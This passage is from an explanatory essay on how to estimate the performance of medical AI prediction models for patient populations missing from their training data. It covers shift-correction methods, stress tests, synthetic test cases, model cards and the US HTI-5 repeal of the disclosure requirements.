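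The test favoured the simulation, because the "accurate" knowledge came from the women in the same trial. It also estimated the effect of an offer, whereas the clinic needs to estimate the accuracy of a prediction. Still, it supports the paper's main argument that leaving out expert judgement is less cautious than it appears. Someone who drops gender, or applies the men's result to everyone, in effect assumes that the difference between men and women is exactly zero, which is a stronger assumption than a range of plausible differences.

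### When the same record means something different

Concept shift is harder to deal with, and MGH CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) describes a likely example. The group, at Massachusetts General Hospital, studied dementia codes on Medicare hospital claims from 2016 to 2018 in more than 3,000 US counties. In every state, over 75% of dementia hospitalisations had a code that didn't specify the type. Codes also tended to lose detail over time, so a patient whose record said Alzheimer's disease at one admission might have only "unspecified dementia" at a later one.

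Coding also varied by place. Counties with more rural residents, more patients eligible for Medicaid, or more Black or Hispanic dementia patients had coding patterns less like the national pattern. The group's statistical model explained 38% of the variation between counties.

MGH CLAI argue that the same diagnosis code can rest on different evidence. At a teaching hospital, it may be based on a brain scan, a specialist's examination and memory tests, while at a rural hospital, a doctor may have entered it during a rushed emergency visit. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients with the code at the teaching hospital have dementia, but only 60 of every 100 at the rural hospital do. If the code is equally common at both hospitals, comparing their records won't reveal this difference, and the reweighted estimate will be wrong.

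Vaguer codes in a county's records may be a warning sign, but they don't show whether the chance that a patient with a given code has dementia differs there, or by how much. The claims data don't show this either, because they record how hospitals code, not which patients had dementia. The group's example of a Boston model failing in rural Mississippi is hypothetical. Tests on local outcomes can have the same problem, because if the outcome is itself a diagnostic code, the test measures how well the system predicts local coding habits.

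One proposed method scores the reliability of each patient's record from six features, such as how specific the codes are and whether the prescriptions match the diagnosis. It then raises the predicted risk for patients with better-than-average records and lowers it for those with worse ones. This improved predictions for all six conditions tested, but the patients were synthetic. At the adjustment strength that worked best for dementia, a record that scores 20% below average halves the patient's predicted risk. That makes sense if a vague code is weak evidence of dementia, but it could do harm by badly underestimating the risk of a rural patient who has dementia and a thin record because no specialist was available.

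### How wrong could the estimate be?

An evaluator who can't rule out concept shift can ask how much of it would change the conclusion. Steingrimsson and colleagues do this with an "exponential tilt". They assume that every patient's odds of the outcome in the target population are the source odds multiplied by the same factor, e^η. A factor of 1 (η = 0) means no concept shift. A factor of 2 raises a patient's risk from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 2/11, or about 18% (odds of 2 to 9).

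The evaluator picks a value of η, recalculates everyone's risk and the system's expected error, and repeats this for other values. The arithmetic is simplest for a system that predicts no emergency admissions, because every admission is then an error. In the two-group example, doubling the odds of admission raises this system's error from 4% to 7.7% in younger patients and from 12% to 21.4% in older ones. The clinic's estimated error rises from 9.6% to 17.3%. Halving the odds instead lowers the clinic's error from 9.6% to 5.1%.

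Nobody can estimate η from the clinic's records alone, but one extra fact can help determine it. If the hospital's data imply that 6% of the clinic's patients will have an emergency admission, and county statistics show 9%, the evaluator can raise η until the implied rate is also 9%. Even a rough figure gives a sensible range of η to try.

The researchers illustrated this with a model that predicts whether heart-surgery patients will die within ten years. In the source population 18.6% died, and the researchers allowed the target's death rate to range from half to twice that. The odds factor ranged from about 0.4 to 3.5, and the estimated Brier score from 0.11 to 0.27. Part of this spread only reflects the higher death rates, but a hospital this uncertain about its own death rate would still learn little about how well the model would perform there.

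A single factor also moves everyone's risk in the same direction, but real differences may raise it for some people and lower it for others. In Dam and colleagues' intensive-care study, one model overestimated the risk for heart-surgery patients and underestimated it for everyone else, so no single value of η could describe both errors.

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, allow the shift to vary between patients. They also ask an easier question, whether a new survival model would beat the existing one at a hospital that has no outcomes yet. The evaluator chooses a limit, γ, on how far local patients' odds of survival may differ from those of source patients with the same pair of predictions. With γ = 0.2, the local odds can be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.22 times the source odds, and the direction of the difference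 can vary between kinds of patient.

For example, the existing model gives a patient a 70% chance of survival and the new one gives 80%. If the true chance is m, the expected Brier score of the new model minus that of the old one is:

(0.8² − 0.7²) − 2 × (0.8 − 0.7) × m = 0.15 − 0.2m

A negative difference favours the new model. If 80% of such patients survive at the source hospital, then with γ = 0.2 the local survival rate is between about 77% and 83%. The difference is then between −0.016 and −0.003, so the new model performs better throughout the range.

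Calculating a range for each model separately and then subtracting would give −0.042 to +0.022, which doesn't show which model performs better. This range is wider because it compares the new model's performance if 83% of patients survive with the old model's if 77% do, which is impossible because both models face the same patients. Choi and colleagues call their bounds "sharp" because they contain every value that is possible under the assumptions and no others.

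To compare two models across a whole hospital, the method averages the range for their performance difference over all patients, widens it to allow for sampling error, and chooses a model only if the range excludes zero. In simulations where the existing model was better, the method with γ = 0.2 correctly chose it in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the amount of data, compared with 7% to 20% when each model had a separate range. The method chose the wrong model at most once in 1,000 runs.

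It was less decisive on real patients. The researchers applied it to a move from a Dutch breast cancer cohort to a German one, from earlier to later Dutch patients, and from one trial of a childhood kidney cancer to the next. They split each dataset in 100 different ways. With γ = 0.2, the method chose a model in 30, 11 and 8 of the 100 splits, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for separate ranges. Its choices always matched the estimates from the outcomes, which it hadn't used. But those estimates favoured the new model every time, so these comparisons didn't test cases where the old model is better.

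The results depend heavily on γ. At 0.5, which lets the odds differ by a factor of up to 1.65, the method identified a better model in only one of the 300 splits. A rural clinic that thinks its patients could differ that much from the source would usually have to wait for outcomes. The ranges were also too narrow when many source patients left the study before their outcome was known. With 70% of patients lost, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 81% to 86% of the time. Even when a clinic learns which model is better, it still doesn't know whether either is good enough to use.

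### Using the system's own confidence

The methods so far need a manageable list of features. For images and text, machine-learning researchers often use the system's outputs instead. Many systems attach a probability to each answer, and if a system is less sure of itself in a new place, it may also be wrong more often. Its average confidence is a poor guide, because systems are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which works as follows:

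1. Run the system on source cases that it didn't see in training and whose right answers are known. Say it gets 5.6% wrong.
2. Find the confidence level that 5.6% of these cases fall below. Say it is 0.70.
3. Run the system on the target cases, whose answers are unknown.
4. Count the share with confidence below 0.70. If it is 9%, the estimated error rate is 9%.

The method requires only that, when the population changes, the share of cases below the threshold still equals the share the system gets wrong, even if they aren't the same cases. On most of the image and text datasets tested, the best version gave estimates that differed from the true accuracy by less than five percentage points on average, and it usually beat the older methods by a wide margin.

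The researchers also tested the method on new subpopulations, which is the closest of their tests to an absent population. This is like learning to recognise dogs from some breeds and then having to recognise dogs of other breeds. On four such datasets, its estimates were off by an average of 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 when the images changed but the subpopulations didn't. Other methods did worse.

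Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift. The same source data and target inputs are compatible with different outcomes in the target population. A method that has only those data gives the same estimate whichever outcomes are true, so it will be wrong for some of them. Evaluators have to assume something about how the populations differ, because more data of the same kind or a better algorithm can't solve this problem.

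In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients at the city hospital have an infection. A cough occurs in 80% of infected patients and 20% of the rest, so 26% of all patients there cough. A simple system flags everyone with a cough. At the clinic, 50% of patients cough, and nobody has tested them for the infection.

Perhaps the clinic just sees more people with coughs, and each has the same chance of infection as a coughing patient in the city, about 31%. That is covariate shift, and the system gets about 36% of the clinic's patients wrong, mostly by flagging people who aren't infected. Or perhaps there is an outbreak, and infected and uninfected people cough as often as they do in the city. Half the clinic's patients would then be infected, and the system would get only 20% wrong. The records are identical in the two cases, so an algorithm can't tell which one applies without outside information,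 such as a doctor's knowledge of whether there is an outbreak.

### Agreement between systems

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a different clue, which is how often several neural networks give the same answer. Earlier researchers had found that, on many datasets, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original data gives nearly a straight line. Drawing that line requires the right answers for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that when it exists, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree fall on almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no right answers. The simpler version of their method has four steps:

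1. Train several neural networks on the source data, or save copies of one network at different stages of training.
2. For each pair, measure how often the two agree on source cases and how often they agree on target cases.
3. Plot one against the other, after a standard transformation (the probit) that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, and fit a straight line. If the points lie far from it, don't trust the method.
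4. Put each network's source accuracy through the same line to estimate its target accuracy.

Suppose the line has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.3. A network that is 94.4% accurate on the source has a transformed accuracy of 1.59. Its predicted transformed accuracy in the target population is 0.85 × 1.59 − 0.3 = 1.05, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%.

Step 3 is the method's main advantage, since most competing methods offer no way to tell when they will fail. Where the relationship was linear, a refined version of the method missed the true accuracy by between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on average. The relationship was not linear for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals, and the refined version's error rose to 5.5 percentage points. That was still better than the 11.9 for average thresholded confidence, and a user could have seen from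 the scattered points that the estimate was not reliable.

The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, so the method doesn't suit the logistic regressions common in clinical prediction. The researchers observed the pattern but can't yet explain it, and Garg and colleagues' proof means it can't hold for every shift. Networks trained on the same data can also share a mistake. If they had all learned to recognise hip fractures partly from the type of scanner, they might agree at a new hospital and all be wrong.

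In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train an evaluator on many models whose accuracy under various shifts is already known, so that it can estimate a new model's accuracy on unlabelled data. They built it for image recognition and for turning questions into database queries. It too needs an assumption, which is that the new shift resembles those it was trained on.

### Where the estimators fail

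Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten of these methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the correlation between a method's ranking of the models and their ranking by actual accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means one no better than chance, and a negative value means the method tends to rank worse models higher. They called a method effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

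| Dataset | What changes | Average thresholded confidence | Agreement-on-the-line | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial blur, noise and similar damage to photos | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds of photos | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Mix of sex and hair colour in portraits | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
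| CheXpert | Demographic mix in chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods did best on artificially damaged images, which developers most often use to test such methods. They did badly on both medical datasets in the table. A method can rank models in the wrong order even when its estimate of each model's accuracy is off by only a few points, but a clinic choosing between systems needs the correct order.

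Yu and colleagues think the methods fail on subpopulations because the models have learned misleading shortcuts. In the CelebA training photos, most of the blond people are women and most of the men have dark hair. Models learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair, so they confidently label blond men as not blond. Any method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy will then overestimate the models' accuracy on blond men. When the researchers tested five of the methods on subpopulations without such a shortcut, the methods worked fairly well. They think the methods did well on NICO++ because changing a photo's background causes mostly covariate shift and little concept shift.

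The CheXpert test was deliberately hard because it used the subgroup on which models were already known to do worst. On that subgroup, someone who picked a chest X-ray model by its agreement score would have tended to pick one of the worse ones. An absent population won't always be that difficult, but a clinic can't tell in advance whether its own is.

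## Stress tests and worst-case subgroups

The estimation methods described so far need records from the clinic, or at least a description of its patients. A developer can run a stress test without either. The developer alters the test cases to imitate a change that a new population might bring, and checks whether the system still works. For instance, the farming-county clinic may have an older scanner or run fewer blood tests, and the developer can imitate both using the city hospital's data.

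People who favour this approach argue that it lets developers find faults early, without collecting any outcomes in the county. If a system fails when the scanner changes, the developer learns this before any patient relies on it. A pass is weaker evidence, because the clinic may differ in ways that nobody thought to test.

### Equal test scores, different failures

Stress tests can also reveal differences between models that score equally well on an ordinary test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Neural network training usually starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce models that rely on different clues. If all those clues work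 on the source population, the held-out test won't reveal the difference.

Researchers trained 50 copies of one image-recognition network that differed only in their random start. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs.

They then did the same with a model, intended partly for places with few specialists, that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten copies had similar AUCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more, and the smaller sample doesn't easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two copies with almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera could get good or bad risk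 estimates depending on which copy the developer shipped.

The evidence from a skin-condition model is weaker. Across ten copies, accuracy on one of the darker skin types (798 images) varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). But the researchers tested four skin types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time.

A genetic example is closer to the problem of an absent population. D'Amour and colleagues trained 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genes, using data from mostly British participants in a large UK study. The models performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on the British test would have been almost the same as choosing at random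 for the non-British participants.

The researchers also tested 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the time of day in each record and removed blood tests that doctors don't need to diagnose the condition. Neither change should matter much to a model that tracks the state of the kidneys, yet the models' scores fell and varied more from model to model. The changes altered the decisions of two models that differed only in their random seed, but mostly for different patients. Records from a small hospital with its own laboratory schedule could differ in similar ways.

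These results apply to individual trained copies, so a developer who retrains a model has to repeat its stress tests. Copies that did well on one test were often no better than the other copies on another test. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend designing tests around the intended use, which requires someone who knows how the new setting differs.

### The worst tenth of cases

Developers may not know which groups to check, especially when a system fails for a combination of traits. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) describe a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its error varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either alone.

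Their method looks for the worst-served group of a given size without naming it in advance. Suppose a system's error rate is 2% for 80% of cases, 10% for another 15%, and 40% for the last 5%. The average is:

0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.1%

The worst tenth of cases consists of the whole 40% group and a third of the 10% group. Its average is:

(0.05 × 40% + 0.05 × 10%) / 0.10 = 25%

Investors use the same calculation, under the name conditional value-at-risk, to estimate average losses in the worst cases.

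In practice, the evaluator sees only whether the system got each case right, not the error rate for that kind of case. Sorting cases by these results would be misleading. In the example, 5.1% of cases are errors, so the worst tenth would contain all of them and have an error rate of 51%, largely because it includes every error that happened by chance. Li and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the expected error from chosen traits, such as age and race. They then average the highest expected errors on separate data and correct for the second model's mistakes.

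The evaluator also has to choose the size of the group, α. For warfarin, the researchers suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Alternatively, the evaluator can set a maximum acceptable error and find the smallest group size that meets it. In the example, if the limit is 20%, that size is 15% of cases, so any group at least that large has an error rate of 20% or less, but a smaller one might not.

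This guarantee covers new mixtures of people already in the data. Formally, the method considers a subgroup Q only if the source population P can be written as:

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, with a at least α

Here Q′ is everyone else and α is the subgroup's share. With α at one tenth, no kind of patient can be more than ten times as common in Q as in P. The 5% of cases with a 40% error rate could therefore make up as much as half the patients at a new clinic. The clinic's overall error would be at most 25%, provided each kind of patient had the same error rate there as in the source. But if the source contains no farm workers with pesticide exposure, the calculation gives them no weight, however badly the system would serve them, because ten times zero is still zero.

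A developer who finds the worst-served group may still be unable to fix the problem. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports that none of the special training methods it covers consistently beat ordinary training on data from all patients. Some subgroups were also too small for performance to be measured precisely.

### Blending X-rays to find a preferred answer

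In *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (2024), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) try to test models slightly beyond the available data. Their method takes chest X-rays from three patients of the same sex, race, age group and COVID status, and blends them in many proportions. The model then classifies each blend. If the model isn't biased toward either answer, it should classify blends of X-rays from COVID-positive patients as positive about as often as it classifies blends from COVID-negative patients as negative.

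The researchers trained models to identify sex, race, age group and COVID status from the X-rays, using only black and white patients in their 40s or 60s for training. On new patients from these groups, the models were about equally accurate for both answers to each task. For COVID, they classified 64% of both negative and positive patients correctly. The blends, however, revealed a "preferred" answer for each task: COVID-negative, female, white and 60s.

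The models then classified patients from the groups left out of training:

| Task | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COVID status | Left-out race, age group or both | 76% of negative and 57% of positive patients correct |
| Sex | Left-out race, age group or both | 92% of women and 80% of men correct |
| Race | Neither black nor white | 71% classified as white |
| Age group | In their 50s | 56% classified as in their 60s |

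The overall AUCs barely fell, so a developer looking only at those would not have noticed the change. For COVID, the models missed 43% of positive patients, up from 36%, and raised fewer false alarms.

The last two rows are harder to interpret, because the models had no correct answer to choose. The 56% for people in their 50s is also only slightly above half. Of the 306 patients who were neither black nor white, 265 were Asian, so the race result is little evidence about other groups. The method also failed to predict that, when only the patients' age group was new, the models would be no better at identifying white patients than black ones, although "white" was the models' preferred answer.

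The FDA has since released the method as a software tool. The agency's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* describes the tool as a way to show whether false positives or false negatives are more likely in a new population. That could help a clinic decide which results to double-check. But the tool works only for image models with two possible answers, and nobody yet knows how many images it needs. Burgon and colleagues add that it can't measure how well a model will perform or show which of two models will perform better.

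### Synthetic patients as test cases

Blended X-rays don't look like those of real patients. A generative model can produce more realistic cases by learning the patterns in real records and then creating new records for a chosen group, such as 5,000 Black women over 70. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025) did this for intensive care in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*. They used the first 24 hours of readings, such as heart rate and blood pressure, from about 151,500 patients in two American databases. They tested systems that predict whether a patient will die and whether the stay will last more than three days.

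The researchers divided patients into 32 groups by age, sex and ethnicity. In each group, they treated the AUC on 80% of the patients as the true one, then tried to estimate it from either the other 20% or a large set of synthetic patients. For predicting deaths in one database, estimates from the small real samples were off by an average of 0.142, and those from synthetic patients by 0.081. For predicting long stays in the other database, the errors were 0.044 and 0.028. The best generator gave more accurate estimates than the small real samples in 72% to 84% of groups.

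However, the comparison favoured the synthetic patients. The generator had trained on everyone in each group, including the 80% whose results served as the truth, while the real samples contained only patients from the other 20%. A hospital with only a small sample couldn't train a generator on so many patients. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that generators tend to smooth out rare patterns, and those patterns may be what makes an unusual group hard to predict.

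This can be hard to detect. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) warns that the people who make and use synthetic data generally don't know which properties of the real data it preserves.

### What a generator can't know

The obvious objection to synthetic test patients is that a generator trained on the city hospital's records has no data on how an absent group differs. If those records include no farm workers with pesticide poisoning, the generator can at best produce city patients labeled as farm workers.

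This objection is correct for any generator that has only the source data. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar method for tabular data and acknowledges that its generator adds no new information. The generator can make better use of a few real cases by using patterns from the rest of the data, but it needs those cases or some other information about the new population. For example, an evaluator can supply the age distribution at a new clinic and have the generator fill in the rest of each record. The method then assumes that everything else relates to age as it did in the source, and the paper explicitly excludes concept shift.

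In *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained two models on CT scans of patients whose body volume was closely linked to their body fat or muscle. When they tested the models on patients for whom that link was different, the average error rose from 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points for body fat and from 1.4 to 5.5 for muscle. Reweighting the results from the source population by sex, age, height and weight predicted errors of only 1.3 and 1.7. Testing on synthetic patients with the target population's traits correctly predicted errors above 3 points for both models.

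But the generator was trained on a broader collection of scans than the models under test. Killeen and colleagues say their result assumes that those scans included patients with traits like those of the target population. The synthetic errors closely matched the real ones only after the researchers also discarded synthetic patients whose body composition didn't fit the target population, and a hospital may not know how to do that.

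Outside knowledge can answer the objection if it concerns what differs, such as a known difference in equipment. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanner. They used a generator to redraw the test images as if another manufacturer's scanner had taken them. Across 18 detectors, the predicted changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with the real changes on the other scanner. The best of the simpler tests, which altered properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, reached 0.30.

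The 0.93 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Performance generally fell when the detectors moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other, and predicting those two directions is enough to produce a high correlation. If every detector followed that pattern, the study's separate measure of rank agreement (0.49, where 1 is perfect) implies that the method had almost no ability to rank detectors on the same scanner. It ranked them better when the researchers changed the patients' recorded sex rather than the scanner. In mammography, it predicted the direction of the change correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated its size.

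The generator had trained on images from both scanners, but without diagnoses. This approach could suit a rural clinic, but the clinic would still have to assume that its patients differ from the source population only in ways the generator has learned to reproduce.

Knowing how common each condition is in the new population can also help. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), errors at a new site came mainly from a different mix of skin conditions, rather than from different demographics or ways of taking photographs. An evaluator who knows the local mix can adjust the proportions of existing or synthetic test cases to match it, provided each condition looks the same in both places.

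The disease rate can show which kind of shift has occurred. In the earlier cough example, about 17% of the clinic's patients would be infected under covariate shift, compared with 50% in an outbreak. A local survey that found a rate near either figure would be strong evidence for the corresponding explanation.

Neither kind of knowledge is enough for the farm workers if pesticide exposure changes their chance of an emergency admission by an unknown amount. A developer can still create synthetic workers at several assumed levels of risk, much as in the earlier sensitivity analysis, and ask a toxicologist whether the level at which the system starts to fail is plausible.

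## Model cards and limits on use

A developer's tests help the farming-county clinic only if the developer reports who was in them. Under the fourth approach, the developer states exactly which groups it tested the system on, and the clinic doesn't rely on the system for anyone else.

People who favour this approach point out that it needs no assumption about overlap or concept shift. The statement that the test included nobody from the county is a fact about the data, whereas an estimate of the system's performance there could be wrong. The statement also takes little work, because the developer already has the data. Many drug labels similarly state that nobody has established the drug's safety and effectiveness in children. Doctors often prescribe such drugs to children anyway, but they know they lack that evidence.

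### What a model card contains

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. AI laboratories now publish longer versions, called system cards, for their general-purpose models. A model card has nine fields, which the last column of the table fills in for the hypothetical system that predicts emergency admissions.

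| Field | What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, whom to contact | Version 2, logistic regression |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Choosing which patients a nurse phones, not refusing anyone care |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could affect performance, and which of them the developer evaluated | Relevant: age, sex, distance to hospital. Evaluated: age and sex |
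| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, and how the developer estimated uncertainty | AUC and calibration, with a threshold of 15% risk |
| Evaluation data | Which datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | 10,000 held-out patients from the city hospital |
| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | 40,000 other patients from the same hospital |
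| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations | Results for women over 65, as well as for women and for over-65s |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Patients with low scores may get less attention |
| Caveats and recommendations | Further tests needed, and relevant groups missing from the evaluation data | No rural patients |

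Two of these fields can reveal an absent population. Under "factors", the developer lists what could matter separately from what it evaluated, so a reader can see that distance to hospital could matter but was not evaluated. Under "caveats", Mitchell and colleagues ask whether the evaluation data lacked any relevant groups.

Results for combinations of traits, such as age and gender, matter too. One of the paper's sample cards is for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. A large share of the older men it labelled as smiling weren't, which an overall score would have hidden. But the photographs had no labels for skin type, so the card couldn't include results for it.

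### A sample entry for an absent population

A developer can fill in all nine fields and still leave the clinic with the wrong impression. Here is an entry that reports only an average:

> Tested on 10,000 patients. AUC 0.82. Average predicted risk 7.4%, actual admission rate 7.3%. Suitable for adults in primary care.

The figures may all be correct, but they don't support the last sentence. The same test could have produced this entry instead:

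| Group | Test patients | Admissions | AUC | Predicted risk | Actual rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City patients aged 18 to 64 | 6,200 | 310 | 0.80 | 5.1% | 5.0% | Tested |
| City patients aged 65 or over | 3,800 | 418 | 0.78 | 11.2% | 11.0% | Tested |
| Rural residents | 0 | – | – | – | – | Not tested. Do not use the score to choose whom to phone until a local test is complete |
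| Farm workers exposed to pesticides | Unknown | – | – | – | – | Unknown. The hospital does not record exposure |

The last two rows describe different gaps. The hospital records addresses, so the developer can confirm that the data includes no rural patients. But because the hospital doesn't record pesticide exposure, the developer can't tell whether it tested the system on any exposed workers, and may never think to list them.

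The card also needs to state the number of test patients, because "tested" can describe a test too small to show much. If a developer tests the system on 12 rural patients and it gets all 12 right, the 95% interval for its error rate still runs from 0 to about 26%.

### The rise and fall of the US requirement

For about two years, the US government has required something close to a model card for many medical prediction tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all hospitals use certified software, which they need for some Medicare programmes.

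ONC published the HTI-1 rule in January 2024. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, which ONC called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health-technology association, also lists out-of-scope uses and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had to manage the tools' risks as well. But HTI-1 did not require them to test the tools, so a developer that had never tested its tool outside the source population could mark the external validation field as unavailable.

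On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove both the source attributes and the risk-management requirement. It set out its reasons in the Federal Register. One was that removal would comply with a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The others were practical:

- Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information while treating patients.
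- After almost a year, ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at one attribute. It also had none that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.
- For HTI-1, ONC had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone. It now believed that the rule's benefits were not appearing.
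- Technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without meeting the same requirements.
- Developers said the requirements were a burden that slowed innovation.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, wrote a letter opposing the removal of model cards (California Department of Justice, 2026). In August 2022, his office had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in commercial decision tools. Many relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and most had little idea how the vendor had built it. Bonta also argued that removing the cards shifts a burden from developers to hospitals. Federal anti-discrimination rules require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability, which is harder if developers don't disclose what their tools use. He wrote that ONC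 should improve the cards if hospitals find them hard to use.

Large health systems may have data scientists who can evaluate a tool, but small rural hospitals typically don't. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA, 2026) argued that without standard disclosures, these hospitals would depend more on vendors' assurances and have no way to check whether the data represent their patients. It asked ONC to look for ways to streamline the requirements instead of eliminating them.

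ONC released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 proposed. But it still removes the source attributes and the risk-management requirement, although a large majority of the public comments opposed dropping the cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency, but said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls to the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. Many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so only the anti-discrimination rule remains for those.

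The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, the rule's general effective date. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives that date and lists three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. The proposal had also scheduled the change to decision-support tools for the general effective date.

### Whether anyone fills in, reads or acts on the cards

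ONC's objection is serious. An entry of "not tested" does not protect rural patients if the clinic never sees it, or sees it and uses the system anyway. Developers bear the cost of the cards whether or not anyone reads them, so it is fair to ask what the cards have achieved.

ONC's evidence is thin, though. Its claim about busy clinicians comes from a letter by a trade association of the developers who had to comply. ONC cites no survey of hospitals and no records of who opened the cards, and a lack of evidence of use after less than a year doesn't show that nobody used them. Busy clinicians are also probably the wrong readers to ask about. Some commenters told ONC that the main readers are the teams who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. Someone on such a team might read a card only once, before the purchase.

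The evidence on the other side mostly shows that people want the information. Bonta cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. Over 150 members responded, and about 90% of them rated transparency about AI as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to think so, and they may not read the information even if they call it important. Bonta's inquiry into hospitals began more than two years before the cards became available, so it is better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that the cards supplied it. The best reply to ONC would be an example of a hospital that had rejected, restricted or retested a tool because of its card, but the letter doesn't mention one.

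Two studies suggest that developers often leave documentation incomplete when nobody requires it. Lu, Callahan and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 of its clinical prediction models with 15 published reporting guidelines (*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, 2022). The median document covered only about two-fifths of the items that applied. Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections they most often left out included evaluation and limitations, where they would report that a population was absent from the data.

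The same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards had been sparse or missing, and downloads then rose somewhat. This suggests that some people notice model cards, but it doesn't show that anyone avoided a model because of a limit stated on its card.

On this evidence, ONC has a reasonable case against requiring developers to show clinicians the information during care. The case against requiring developers to supply it at all is weaker, because a purchasing team can't act on an undisclosed gap, and developers often don't disclose gaps voluntarily.

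### What voluntary schemes still ask for

Hospitals can still ask vendors for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and request them again with every update. A large hospital system may get vendors to agree, but a single rural clinic has less bargaining power and would benefit most if larger customers made vendors publish the information.

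The Coalition for Health AI has its own voluntary card, which covers a tool's intended uses, target patients and known risks, along with measures of its usefulness, fairness and safety. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), the coalition has deployed such cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente.

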